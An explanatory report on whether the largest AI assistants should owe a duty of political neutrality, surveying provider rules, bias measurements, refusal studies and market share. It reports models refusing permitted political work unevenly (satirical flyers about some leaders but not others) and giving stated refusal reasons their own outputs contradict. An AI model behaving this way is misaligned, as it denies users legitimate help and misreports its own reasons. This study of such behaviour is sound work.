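# Should dominant AI assistants have a duty of political neutrality?

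## What would political neutrality require of an AI assistant?

An AI assistant is a product, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, that answers questions and does tasks in conversation. It runs on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce more. The company that offers the assistant, its provider, decides how it should behave, including on political topics. For example, the provider decides whether the assistant gives an opinion on abortion, which arguments it lists for and against a tax, and whether it will draft a speech for a candidate.

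A politically neutral assistant would treat people and opinions from opposing political sides alike. Providers already say they aim for this. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) opens with the statement that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. The dispute is over whether the largest providers should have a duty to be neutral, modeled on that of a common carrier, a business such as a railway or telephone company that carries people, goods or messages and must serve all customers without unjust discrimination. People who argue about such a duty often have different obligations in mind, and an assistant could meet one while failing another.

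### How a provider sets an assistant's political behaviour

A model learns the patterns in its training text. If that text contains more arguments against a policy than for it, or better written ones, the model will tend to reproduce the imbalance. *Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (Kuenzler and Schmid, 2025) traces bias to training data, algorithms, and deliberate decisions by AI companies. *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) adds the user's side of the conversation as a cause. It concludes that true neutrality is neither feasible nor universally desirable, though it argues that providers can approximate it.

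After this first round of learning, the provider trains the assistant on human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers to the same question and pick the better one. The provider trains a second program, a reward model, to predict those choices, and then adjusts the assistant so that its answers score well. (The researcher Jonathan Stray sketches the method in an essay on neutrality discussed below.) If most raters find one side's phrasing more reasonable, the reward model can learn that preference even if nobody involved intends anything political. Kuenzler and Schmid warn that additional training meant to limit certain kinds of content can also inadvertently introduce more bias.

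Providers also write down how they want their models to behave and train the models to comply. The fullest public example is OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI wants the assistant to give the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives on a moral question such as whether euthanasia should be legal, without taking a stance. If asked whether slavery should be legal, the assistant should say plainly that slavery is wrong, and if asked whether the Earth is flat, it should give the evidence. When a topic has several serious sides, it should give the strongest arguments for each and divide its attention according to how widely people accept each view and how well the evidence supports it. If a user asks for only one side, it should give only that side. It should not refuse to discuss a polarizing topic, because OpenAI regards refusal as "itself a form of agenda".

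Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a comparable document called a constitution. In it, the company says it wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude, rightly, as fair and trustworthy (quoted in the online essay *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*). These documents are evidence of what a company intends, which is weaker than evidence of what its product does. OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and Anthropic concedes that Claude's behaviour might not always match the constitution.

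The last instrument is the system prompt, instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Users usually do not see it. The provider and another kind of company, the deployer, can each rewrite a system prompt in an afternoon without retraining the model.

A deployer is a business or group that builds its own product on a provider's model. For example, a bank and a campaign group may both run chatbots on OpenAI's model. OpenAI calls these customers developers, while Anthropic calls them operators. A company can be both provider and deployer, as OpenAI is when it offers ChatGPT to the public. Deployers matter for neutrality because they can change the model's politics. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority: a few fixed rules come first, then the company's own system-level instructions, then the deployer's, then the user's, then loose guidelines that context alone can displace.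 The instruction to be objective is only a user-level default, so deployers and users can both override it.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a deployer instructs the model to answer as someone who opposes affirmative action, and a user then asks whether it believes in affirmative action. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should answer "No" and give an argument, and the usual neutral reply would be a violation. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know that the deployer has replaced the default. It limits such customization through usage policies that forbid certain forms of intentional deception, and in ChatGPT itself the assistant must not let third-party customization introduce biases that undermine a user's ability to form an informed opinion.

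OpenAI replaced that October 2025 text a year later, but the part about politics seems to have survived. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the ranking of instructions was "fundamentally unchanged" and that user-level defaults could still be overridden. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the model may take a side when asked and should otherwise approach questions objectively.

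OpenAI has two reasons for leaving so much to others. First, it expects deployers who put overly restrictive rules on their users to lose out in an open market. Second, it argues in a March 2026 post on its approach to the Model Spec that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, it would end up adjudicating morality on a very broad scale.

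### Four duties that share one name

"Neutrality" can mean any of the following.

| Duty | Who owes it, and to whom | What would breach it |
|---|---|---|
| Access duty: do not refuse or degrade service because of a customer's politics | The provider, to users and deployers; a deployer that serves the public, to its own customers | Closing an account, slowing a service or charging more because of the customer's political views |
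| Answer duty: make the assistant's own answers politically even-handed | The provider, to the people who ask; a deployer too, if the duty extends to those who replace the provider's defaults | Answers that systematically favour one side, or good work for one side and poor work for the other |
| Source duty: do not favour or bury outside sources because of their politics | Whoever controls which sources the assistant retrieves and shows, to publishers and to readers | Dropping a newspaper or research institute from answers because of its political outlook |
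| Disclosure duty: tell users about political aims or limits built into the assistant | Whoever set the aim or limit, provider or deployer, to the user | A hidden instruction to argue for one party's position |

Voter ID can illustrate all four. Some US states require voters to show identification at the polls. Supporters say that this deters fraud and builds confidence in elections, while opponents say that it keeps eligible citizens without the right documents from voting. A user might ask an assistant whether their state should require ID, and an advocacy group might ask the same assistant to help write a leaflet on the issue.

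The access duty concerns whom the provider serves and on what terms, and has little to do with what the user reads. An assistant that told everyone voter ID was a bad idea would satisfy it, provided that it served supporters and opponents on the same terms. In the leaflet example, the provider would breach this duty if it helped groups that oppose voter ID and turned away groups that support it. That would be viewpoint discrimination, meaning worse treatment because of the opinion someone holds or expresses.

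Turning away both groups is harder to classify, and providers have done something close to it. In its *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, OpenAI prohibits lobbying and political campaigning, which it defines as producing or distributing campaign messages at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. So if voter ID were on the state's ballot, the ban would probably cover a mass leaflet campaign for either side, but it might not cover a leaflet on the general merits of voter ID. Anthropic's earlier policy went further and barred users from promoting any political "issue or position", which would have covered both. Anthropic narrowed the ban to deceptive or disruptive uses after users complained that it got in the way of policy research, civic education and political writing.

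None of these rules favors a political side, so an access duty that forbids only discrimination would allow them, while a duty to serve all comers might prohibit them. The choice between these duties also affects people who never deal with the provider. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* binds the end users of other companies' products that run on Claude, so a refusal in that policy could apply to a group that was only using a leaflet-design app.

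Under the answer duty, the user's question becomes the hard case. An assistant that simply replied "yes" or "no" would clearly breach that duty, but an answer can be slanted without containing an opinion or a false sentence. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) lists ways to mislead with true facts alone, including omission, cherry-picked examples and selective doubt about the credibility of sources. For example, an answer could report how popular ID requirements are and leave out the citizens who lack the documents, or do the reverse. Stray's test is whether people on each side would say that an answer fairly includes their view. Both sides should approve at the same rate, and that rate should be as high as possible.

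Stray also rules out requiring that the assistant never change anyone's mind. A provider could train for that by penalizing any shift in how users intend to vote, but this would reward the model for hiding good arguments, or even lying, whenever the truth might change someone's mind.

For the leaflet, an answer duty would require the assistant to do the job equally well for either group. The leaflet wouldn't have to present both sides, since people don't expect that of advocacy, but the assistant couldn't write a forceful one for one group and a weak one full of caveats for the other. Researchers can check this with a paired-prompt test, sending a model matching requests from opposing sides and comparing the replies. The access and answer duties overlap here, because a deliberately weak leaflet is both a slanted answer and a degraded service.

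The source duty applies when the assistant searches the web before replying. For the voter ID question, it might find a state election office, a civil-rights organisation, a conservative policy institute and several newspapers. Filtering out the policy institute for its conservatism or the civil-rights organisation for its liberalism would breach the duty, but the assistant could still exclude either for a record of fabricating figures. Outsiders can find it difficult to tell which motive lay behind a removal. Srinivasan, in a law-journal blog post, describes how an assistant that writes one combined answer can omit or bury its sources. She argues that missing attribution does harm even when the answer is accurate, because readers cannot evaluate it and publishers lose visibility. She proposes that assistants disclose what they relied on, with links where feasible. Her argument is about consumer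 protection rather than politics, but the same links would let a reader notice if every source on voter ID came from one political side. An assistant that answers from training alone has no list of sources to inspect, so the duty is much harder to apply.

A disclosure duty would permit the assistant to take sides so long as the user knows. A party could run a chatbot that argues for voter ID if it labeled the chatbot accordingly. OpenAI's affirmative-action example would fail this duty if the deployer didn't disclose the customization, although OpenAI's own rules allow it. The US Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection agency, has moved in this direction with a proposed statement, quoted by PYMNTS, that treats covert ideological steering as possible consumer deception. The advocacy group would benefit as well, since it could learn from published limits on campaign material whether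 the assistant will help with the leaflet before starting work. The duty's weakness is that it covers only aims and limits that somebody chose, and not an unintended tilt from training data, which a provider may not know exists.

### The dispute over a duty

A telephone company carries other people's words. If a caller argues for voter ID, the company has said nothing about voter ID, and a rule that it must connect every caller leaves it as silent as before. An assistant composes its own words. The answer to the user's question did not exist until the model produced it. The access duty thus has a close counterpart in telephone service, whereas the answer duty has none. The leaflet lies somewhere between, with the group supplying the position and the assistant the sentences. (Whether a court would call an assistant a common carrier depends on a separate legal test.)

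The argument for a duty starts from private power over public debate. Stray thinks AI systems will almost certainly soon be the main way people learn about the world, including politics. Kuenzler and Schmid argue that if a few corporations dominate that market, their choices about which perspectives to present or omit will narrow the range of opinion available to citizens and may undermine democratic processes. Users may never notice the slant. Opponents can answer a slanted newspaper editorial because it is public, but they never see a slanted reply about voter ID on one person's screen. The people who write the behaviour rules are also unelected. On this view, a company that answers millions of such questions holds a kind of power that societies have long insisted on supervising, and a duty of neutrality would protect whichever side the company's staff disfavour.

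Opponents answer that a legal duty of neutrality would give the same power to the state. They say that a provider's decision about how its product should discuss voter ID is a decision about speech, and that a law dictating the answer compels a private speaker to say what the government prefers. The libertarian magazine Reason holds that private companies have no obligation to be neutral about political messages, and that the First Amendment restrains the government, not them. Opponents add that an official with political interests would have to decide which answers count as neutral. FIRE, a free-speech group, points to Missouri's attorney general, who threatened to investigate OpenAI after ChatGPT ranked Donald Trump lowest among recent presidents on antisemitism. In a letter to Google's chief executive about federal pressure on chatbots, Senator Markey's office (2025) called the use of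 political power to modify companies' speech "dangerous and unconstitutional", even if the claims of bias were accurate. Even without losing in court, a provider may decide that the easiest course is to give the answers such an official wants.

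## Do AI assistants lean politically, and how is that measured?

A duty of neutrality is easier to defend if the largest assistants already favour one side. A model leans politically if its answers systematically tilt toward one side on a stated test. Most tests that compare left with right in American terms find that models lean left, but the size of the lean depends heavily on the test. Questionnaires measure which statements a model will agree with, surveys measure how slanted its answers look to readers, and paired-prompt tests measure whether it works equally well for both sides. Providers release new models every few months, so most published scores describe models that already have successors.

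### Political questionnaires

The easiest method is to give a model a political quiz written for people. Researchers often use the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire from 2001 with 62 statements, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The website scores the answers on two scales, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. In studies from 2023 and 2024, ChatGPT and similar models scored as left-libertarian.

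Many of those studies gave the quiz only a few times, with one wording of the instructions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the set-up matters. It used eight freely downloadable models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, and sampled 300 set-ups that varied the language, the instructions, the answer format and the order of the options. On average across these set-ups, most models still came out left-libertarian. But the instructions, the language and the answer format each shifted the coordinates considerably, so a single run cannot separate a model's disposition from the effects of the set-up. The coordinates also moved when the models were asked to write out their reasoning before choosing an option.

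The quiz's scoring is also flawed. The formula is secret, so Debevc and colleagues reconstructed it by submitting 372 random sets of answers. Only 18 statements affect the economic score, while 43 affect the social score and one, about monopolies, affects neither. Each economic statement therefore carries more weight, and random answers produce about two and a half times as much variance on the economic axis as on the social axis.

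A centrist result is particularly hard to interpret. A model that picks options at random, or always picks the first one, scores exactly in the centre once the researchers average its scores across different orderings of the options. The smallest models in the study scored near the centre, and the researchers warn against reading that as moderation.

A single left-right score can also hide conflicting behaviour. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that closed models, which outsiders can use but not download, scored as markedly more culturally progressive than open-weight ones. When they had models classify news articles by political slant, the models frequently labelled neutral articles as left-leaning. Progressive models that had simply mistaken the left for the centre would be expected to label those articles right-leaning instead.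 The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content.

### Ratings by ordinary users

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) instead asked Americans to judge the answers. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, on subjects such as school vouchers, birthright citizenship and the death penalty, then showed people the answers in head-to-head comparisons without naming the models (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) gives a total of 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people.

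On 18 of the 30 questions, users saw a left-leaning slant in nearly all the models' answers. Republicans saw this slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in the models of seven, so it is hard to attribute the result to Republican suspicion of technology companies. Users rated OpenAI's models the most slanted and Google's the least, with OpenAI's perceived slant about four times as large. The models of Elon Musk's company xAI, which advertises unbiased answers, were rated the second most slanted. Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

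One death-penalty answer illustrates the slant readers perceived. It came from an Alibaba model and supported abolition on the ground that human life is always valuable, without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. When the researchers instructed a Google model to be neutral, it produced strong arguments for both positions. Users found such answers less biased and of higher quality, so a short instruction can reduce at least some of the perceived lean.

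The method's main weakness is that readers can be wrong. According to Harrison, Hall acknowledges that an answer can look neutral without being accurate, or the reverse. The questions were mostly about values, and Hall's team planned further work on issues where the facts are clear. Surveys of this size are also too expensive to repeat for every new model, and this one is from May 2025, several model generations ago. The survey measured how slanted the answers looked, not whether they changed anyone's mind.

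### Paired prompts and the providers' own tests

Providers need a test they can repeat for each new model. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes in full a paired-prompt test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. In one pair, one request takes the Democratic side on healthcare and the other takes the Republican side. The tasks include persuasive essays, evaluations of evidence, stories and jokes.

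A second model, the grader, reads both replies and scores them on three measures. The main one is even-handedness, meaning whether the two replies are similarly helpful, detailed and well supported. A pair would score badly if, for example, one side got three paragraphs and the other a few bullet points. The grader also checks whether each reply acknowledges opposing views and whether the model being tested refused the request.

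In Anthropic's November 2025 comparison of even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%. Anthropic treats these four scores as roughly equal. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. The test conditions were not fully equal, because Anthropic ran its own models with a system prompt it had recently updated to ask for even-handedness, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably change the results.

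Anthropic also used one of its own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the grader. To check its grades, the company regraded a sample with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude on 92% of pairs. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. But both models could still be wrong, since they may have learned the same errors from similar training text. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most on Llama 4's replies. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply looked helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

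The test's design has other limits. It covers mostly American issues, counts every topic equally and looks at only one reply at a time. It could also miss a slant that affects both replies in the same way, as when both leaflets in a pair about voter ID use one side's vocabulary.

Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish a good result. Fortune (2025) noted that the post appeared while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". But the company released the prompts and grading instructions, so outsiders can rerun the test.

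On 14 October 2026 Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, found no mention of the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error in the pages it checked. The site ran its own test of 36 pairs with a judge from outside Anthropic, which rated Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. This is a weak check, because even a perfect 36 is statistically compatible with a true rate of around 90%. When the site repeated some of the prompts, it found stronger evidence of uneven answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna than from Claude, for which it retested only one pair.

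Anthropic has also made the subject a regular part of its safety reporting. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released with them in September, has a section on political bias and even-handedness. But if scores are now near 99%, the test can no longer reliably tell good models apart.

For its October 2025 test, OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions for each topic that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. The neutral question on immigration asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative version says the country is "being invaded" and asks why the military isn't at the border.

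GPT-5 then graded the answers from 0 to 1, where lower is better, for five kinds of bias:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side when several deserve attention
- refusing a political question without good reason

The worst bias scores for the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and OpenAI reported that the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Bias was slight on neutral questions and moderate on charged ones. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. This is consistent with a left lean, but it could also mean that the liberal questions were more provocative.

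OpenAI also estimated from real traffic that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show any sign of political bias. The figure is a share of all responses, including those about recipes and computer code, and OpenAI attributes it partly to how rare politically slanted questions are. If one response in a thousand dealt with politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that one political response in ten was biased.

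OpenAI based the grading on its Model Spec, so the test measures how closely the models follow the company's own standard. Edwards (2025) argued in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* that the paper's details do not match its language of objectivity. OpenAI also excluded answers that rely on web search, so the results do not bear on a duty regarding sources.

### Refusals

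A model can also treat people unequally by declining to help some of them. The largest recent study of this is *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content moderation decisions. In March 2026 the Board sent ten models seven kinds of request about leaders and institutions in ten places, repeated each request five times, and got 13,524 usable responses. Five of the places, Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, enforce laws against criticizing the authorities. The other five, Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US, have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

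Two of the requests were for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick). On average, the models refused 14% of these requests when the target was in one of the freer places and 34% when it was in one of the restrictive ones. The Board wrote in English from an Australian internet address, so none of the restrictive laws applied to the person asking. Refusal rates varied widely among the models, as the figures for eight of them show.

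| Model | Refusals, freer places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles in all five attempts for each. It refused all five times for each of Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand and the Saudi crown prince. One refusal, concerning Turkey's president, cited a rule that "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", but the flyers against Trump and Charles contradict this. The Oversight Board warns that a model's stated reasons are not reliable evidence of why it refused.

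Models refused requests for opinions, however, at the same rate for both groups of places, 41%. When they answered, they were more likely to support the freer governments, but also more likely to advise against protesting the restrictive ones. They usually cited legal risk or danger to the protester rather than approval of the government. So the refusals may come from caution rather than sympathy, though the effect is the same for someone in Brisbane who wants a flyer.

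Restrictive laws do not explain all the refusals. Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about Taiwan, which has strong protections for speech, compared with an average of 7.5% for the other four free places. The study used only two prompts for critical material and tested the underlying models rather than the consumer apps.

In Anthropic's earlier paired-prompt test of two of the same models, Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% of requests and Opus 4.1 refused 5%. In the Board's study, Opus 4.1 refused an average of 47.5% of requests for critical material about Chile, Japan, the UK and the US. Anthropic asked mainly about American policy and used its own system prompt, while the Board asked for attacks on named leaders and institutions and used a generic one-line prompt. A regulator measuring how often Claude refuses political work could therefore get a low or high rate depending on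 the prompts it chose.

### The language of the question

Both providers tested mainly in English. OpenAI reported early signs that the same kinds of bias appear across regions, but this doesn't show whether a model takes the same position in each language. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 models, 16 languages and 14 topics.

For every combination, the researchers had the model write ten passages in favour of a position, ten against it and ten neutral ones. Software converted each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a simple classifier learned to separate the passages for and against. The researchers then used the classifier to place the neutral passages on a scale from −1 to +1 between the two sides. They call the average position of these passages the neutral point. Because each model's own passages define the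 ends of the scale, the researchers did not have to decide in advance where the political centre lies.

The neutral point changed with the language. Language accounted for 62% of the variation that followed a consistent pattern, the topic for 26% and the choice of model for 12%. Each language's lean also depended on the topic. Two languages could be far apart on democracy but closer together, or in the opposite order, on another topic, so a provider cannot fix the problem by applying a single correction to each language.

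Those percentages need careful interpretation because the consistent pattern made up only 12% of the total variation. The other 88% came from differences among prompts on the same topic in the same language, so a single answer is a poor guide to where a model stands. The researchers also used only one set of translations, so its wording could account for part of the language effect. To check this, they swapped near-synonyms within a language, which moved the neutral point by 0.163, compared with 0.284 for a change of language and 0.085 for a change of model.

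Amayuelas and colleagues also applied Anthropic's paired method to 12,318 pairs of for-and-against passages. Their grader rated 14.5% of the pairs uneven. On gender, immigration and climate change, 60% to 75% of pairs were even-handed, compared with more than 82% on every other topic. In uneven pairs, the side in favour came out ahead 11.5 times as often as the side against, and it came out ahead more often in all 11 models. The models hedged more, and refused more often, when asked to argue against a position.

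"In favour" meant something specific for each topic, such as supporting environmental policies or gender policies, and the researchers do not classify those positions as left or right. On the three worst topics, though, most Americans would place the favoured side on the left.

### Where the tests agree and clash

The methods mostly agree that AI assistants lean left in American terms. Questionnaires and readers' ratings both show this lean, and the uneven pairs on gender, immigration and climate point the same way. The methods also agree fairly well about Google. Readers rated its models the least slanted, and its Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest in Anthropic's 2025 comparison.

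Measurements of Grok's political lean conflict. Readers rated xAI's models the second most left-leaning, yet Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) cites one study that put Grok with the left-leaning majority and another that found it to be the only right-leaning model of eight. These results could all be correct, because they come from different versions of Grok and different tasks.

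Scores from different graders are even harder to compare. Vlahos and colleagues gave four models the same encyclopedia articles about politicians and the same definition of neutrality. DeepSeek's model rated 86.9% of the articles neutral, while Claude rated 25%. In the language study, three graders rated between 85.9% and 97.2% of pairs even-handed, though they agreed on which topics were worst. A law requiring 95% even-handedness would mean little unless it also named the grader, and defining neutrality is a harder problem.

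A model that shows a political lean on a questionnaire might not show one in ordinary use. The questionnaire forces the model to judge a statement such as "abortion should be legal", while most users want an explanation, a summary or a draft. A model that picks the left-wing option every time could still write equally good leaflets for both sides. Providers also train assistants to avoid giving opinions, and a forced choice overrides that training.

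Debevc and colleagues instructed models to adopt different political personas and detect hate speech. The personas changed the results only modestly, and much less than model size did.

Conversely, an assistant that declines to give opinions would look neutral to anyone who asked for its views, but could still add more caveats to the essays it writes for one side. An answer duty is about what users receive, so paired prompts and samples of real conversations are better evidence of whether an assistant meets it than quiz scores are.

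### Why models lean

Outsiders can rarely see a model's training text, its raters' choices or the provider's internal decisions, so most evidence about what causes the lean is indirect.

The best evidence on training text concerns governments. Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a May 2026 study in *Nature* that found that state-influenced text in other languages can affect American models. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered that it is generally not considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it answered that this depends on the definition of democracy. The researchers found no evidence that governments had set out to influence chatbots, but they expect them to try.

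The language study also points toward training text, or some other cause that providers share. Amayuelas and colleagues could use the average of the other ten models to predict much of how each model's neutral point varied across languages and topics (mean correlation 0.61). The models come from nine developers in five countries, who are unlikely to have all chosen the same pattern. However, the models received identical translated prompts, which could account for some of the similarity.

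Human feedback is a plausible cause of the left lean if the raters are more liberal than the public. Amayuelas and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Faulborn and others that found more left-leaning results in models trained to follow instructions. This suggests that the later training adds to the lean, but that training reflects the provider's written rules as well as the raters' choices, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

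Providers' deliberate choices are easiest to document when they say they are trying to remove a lean. Since early 2024, Anthropic has rewarded Claude during training for answers that fit a list of character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as either conservative or liberal. Another is to acknowledge the value of traditional institutions alongside progressive views. Providers' choices probably also explain why some models give political opinions more readily than others. In the Oversight Board's study, Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and both DeepSeek models almost never refused to give one, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash were among the most likely to refuse.

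An AI product may still be less neutral than its company intended. xAI presented Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written entirely by Grok, as a more neutral alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk has called "Wokepedia". Vlahos and colleagues compared 1,394 pairs of articles about politicians from the two encyclopedias. Their four judges, one of which was Grok, rated 39% of the Grokipedia articles as biased, compared with 29.7% of the Wikipedia articles. Grokipedia especially favoured politicians on the economic right, while Wikipedia especially favoured social liberals. Grok also rated Grokipedia as less neutral than Wikipedia, but by a smaller margin than the other judges did.

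## How much power do the largest assistants have over political information?

The case for a duty depends on how much power the largest providers have, since few people would want a law to correct the politics of an assistant with a thousand users. That power could take two forms, market power and influence. Market power is a company's ability to treat customers badly without losing them, because they have no good alternative. Influence is the ability to change what people think or do. An electricity company can have a great deal of market power and no influence over voters, and a radio host can have the reverse. Arguments for an access duty usually start from market power, while an answer duty is mainly a response to influence.

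### How many people use each assistant

ChatGPT is the largest assistant on every common measure of size, but estimates of its share run from under half to more than four-fifths. *Gemini破10億 流量仍不及對手一半* (林, 2026) gives October figures from Similarweb, which estimates web traffic, and end-of-May figures from Sensor Tower, which tracks apps. *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports Graphite's estimate, which combines website and app sessions. Pew Research Center (2026) asked American adults which assistants they ever use.

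| Measure | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to AI websites worldwide, October 2026 | 55.7% | 24.2% | 11.5% |
| Share of the assistant-app market, end of May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Website and app sessions across six assistants, September 2026 | over 81% | – | – |
| US adults who ever use it, February 2026 | 44% | 24% | 6% |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each firm counts. Someone who opens ChatGPT twenty times a day and Gemini once counts as one user of each, but as twenty ChatGPT sessions and one Gemini session. Similarweb's *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's app has the most monthly users and the largest share of them returning on a given day, so its market share should look larger when firms count sessions instead of users.

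The web figures also understate Google's reach because they leave out phone apps, and Google builds Gemini into Android, Chrome, its office software and its search engine. Google announced in August that the Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users. As 林 points out, this total excludes AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google Search, which also has more than a billion monthly users. ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users in June and, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), 1.2 billion weekly users by November.

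These shares have changed quickly. Claude's share of web visits rose from 2.3% to 11.5% in a year, and Gemini's from 13.6% to 24.2%. In app data that Fortune (2026) reported in February, ChatGPT's share had fallen from 69.1% to 45.3% in twelve months, while Grok's had grown from 1.6% to 15.2%. ChatGPT's decline on the web has since slowed or stopped. It has regained a little share there since April, and Gemini has slipped from a peak of about 27.8%.

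### News and elections

About half of American adults use chatbots, but *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that only 13% use them for news. It also found that 60% read the AI summaries at the top of search results. A slant in those summaries could therefore reach many people who never chose to consult an assistant.

Surveys before the November 2026 midterms give different estimates of how many people used AI for the election. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, Labow (2026) reports a September poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. It found that 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, and 10% had used or planned to use it to decide whom to vote for. Pew surveyed 5,273 adults in mid-October and found that 8% used AI chatbots for election information of any kind.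 According to the local news report *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 40% of that group, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose a candidate.

The wording explains at least part of the gap. AP-NORC included people who only planned to use AI, while Pew asked what people were doing at the time. AP-NORC also asked about "AI" rather than chatbots, so some respondents may have had search summaries in mind. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026), which surveyed 1,000 adults in April, found that 63% were uncomfortable with using a chatbot to help them pick a candidate.

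Records of real conversations point toward the lower figures. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* (2026), which used data Anthropic released for April and May, found that politics made up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude, roughly the same as home furnishing. Nearly half of the political requests produced an explanation, and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. In the eight states with enough data that held primaries in May, the share of conversations about politics rose by about 20% compared with 22 states that voted later.

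*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites a later count, Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from the last week of September. Elections and voting accounted for 0.51% of them, and requests for a voting recommendation for about 0.01%. But 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and the assistant's answers could show a political lean in any of those, including an answer to a student's question about rent control. Claude's users also do more programming than ChatGPT's, so politics may take up a larger share of conversations with other assistants.

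A small share of a very large total can still matter. According to Free Systems, Facebook executives used to defend the company by saying that political content was only about 6% of what users saw. This was true, but it did not settle the argument about Facebook.

### Popular or unavoidable?

A bottleneck is a point that people have to pass through to get what they want, such as the only telephone line to a house. A popular restaurant isn't a bottleneck, because anyone who dislikes the food can eat elsewhere.

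Someone looking for political information can open another assistant, run a search or read a newspaper instead of asking ChatGPT, and many already do. In Pew's February survey, 49% of adults used some chatbot and 44% used ChatGPT, so only about 5% used a chatbot but not ChatGPT. Since 24% used Gemini, at least 19% must have used both Gemini and ChatGPT, assuming the people who named Gemini also counted themselves as chatbot users. People still use search too. EMARKETER's *Google and ChatGPT's shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search* (2026) reports a 95% overlap between ChatGPT's users and Google's.

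Switching assistants looks fairly easy. Users mainly lose what the old assistant has learned about them, and they can transfer some of that. When Velez and colleagues recruited people for a new chatbot, they asked those who already used AI to have their usual assistant write a "handoff document" describing their preferences, which the new chatbot could then use. The researchers were paying these people, though, so the exercise shows that users can switch this way but is only weak evidence of how many would bother.

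Default settings can limit competition between assistants. Srinivasan argues that the important choice now happens before users compare assistants, when a side button, a long press or a spoken wake word opens a particular one. If a single company controls that trigger, rivals may struggle to get noticed. A 2025 ruling in the US government's antitrust case against Google restricted exclusive default contracts, including for the Gemini app, but Google can still put Gemini in its own products.

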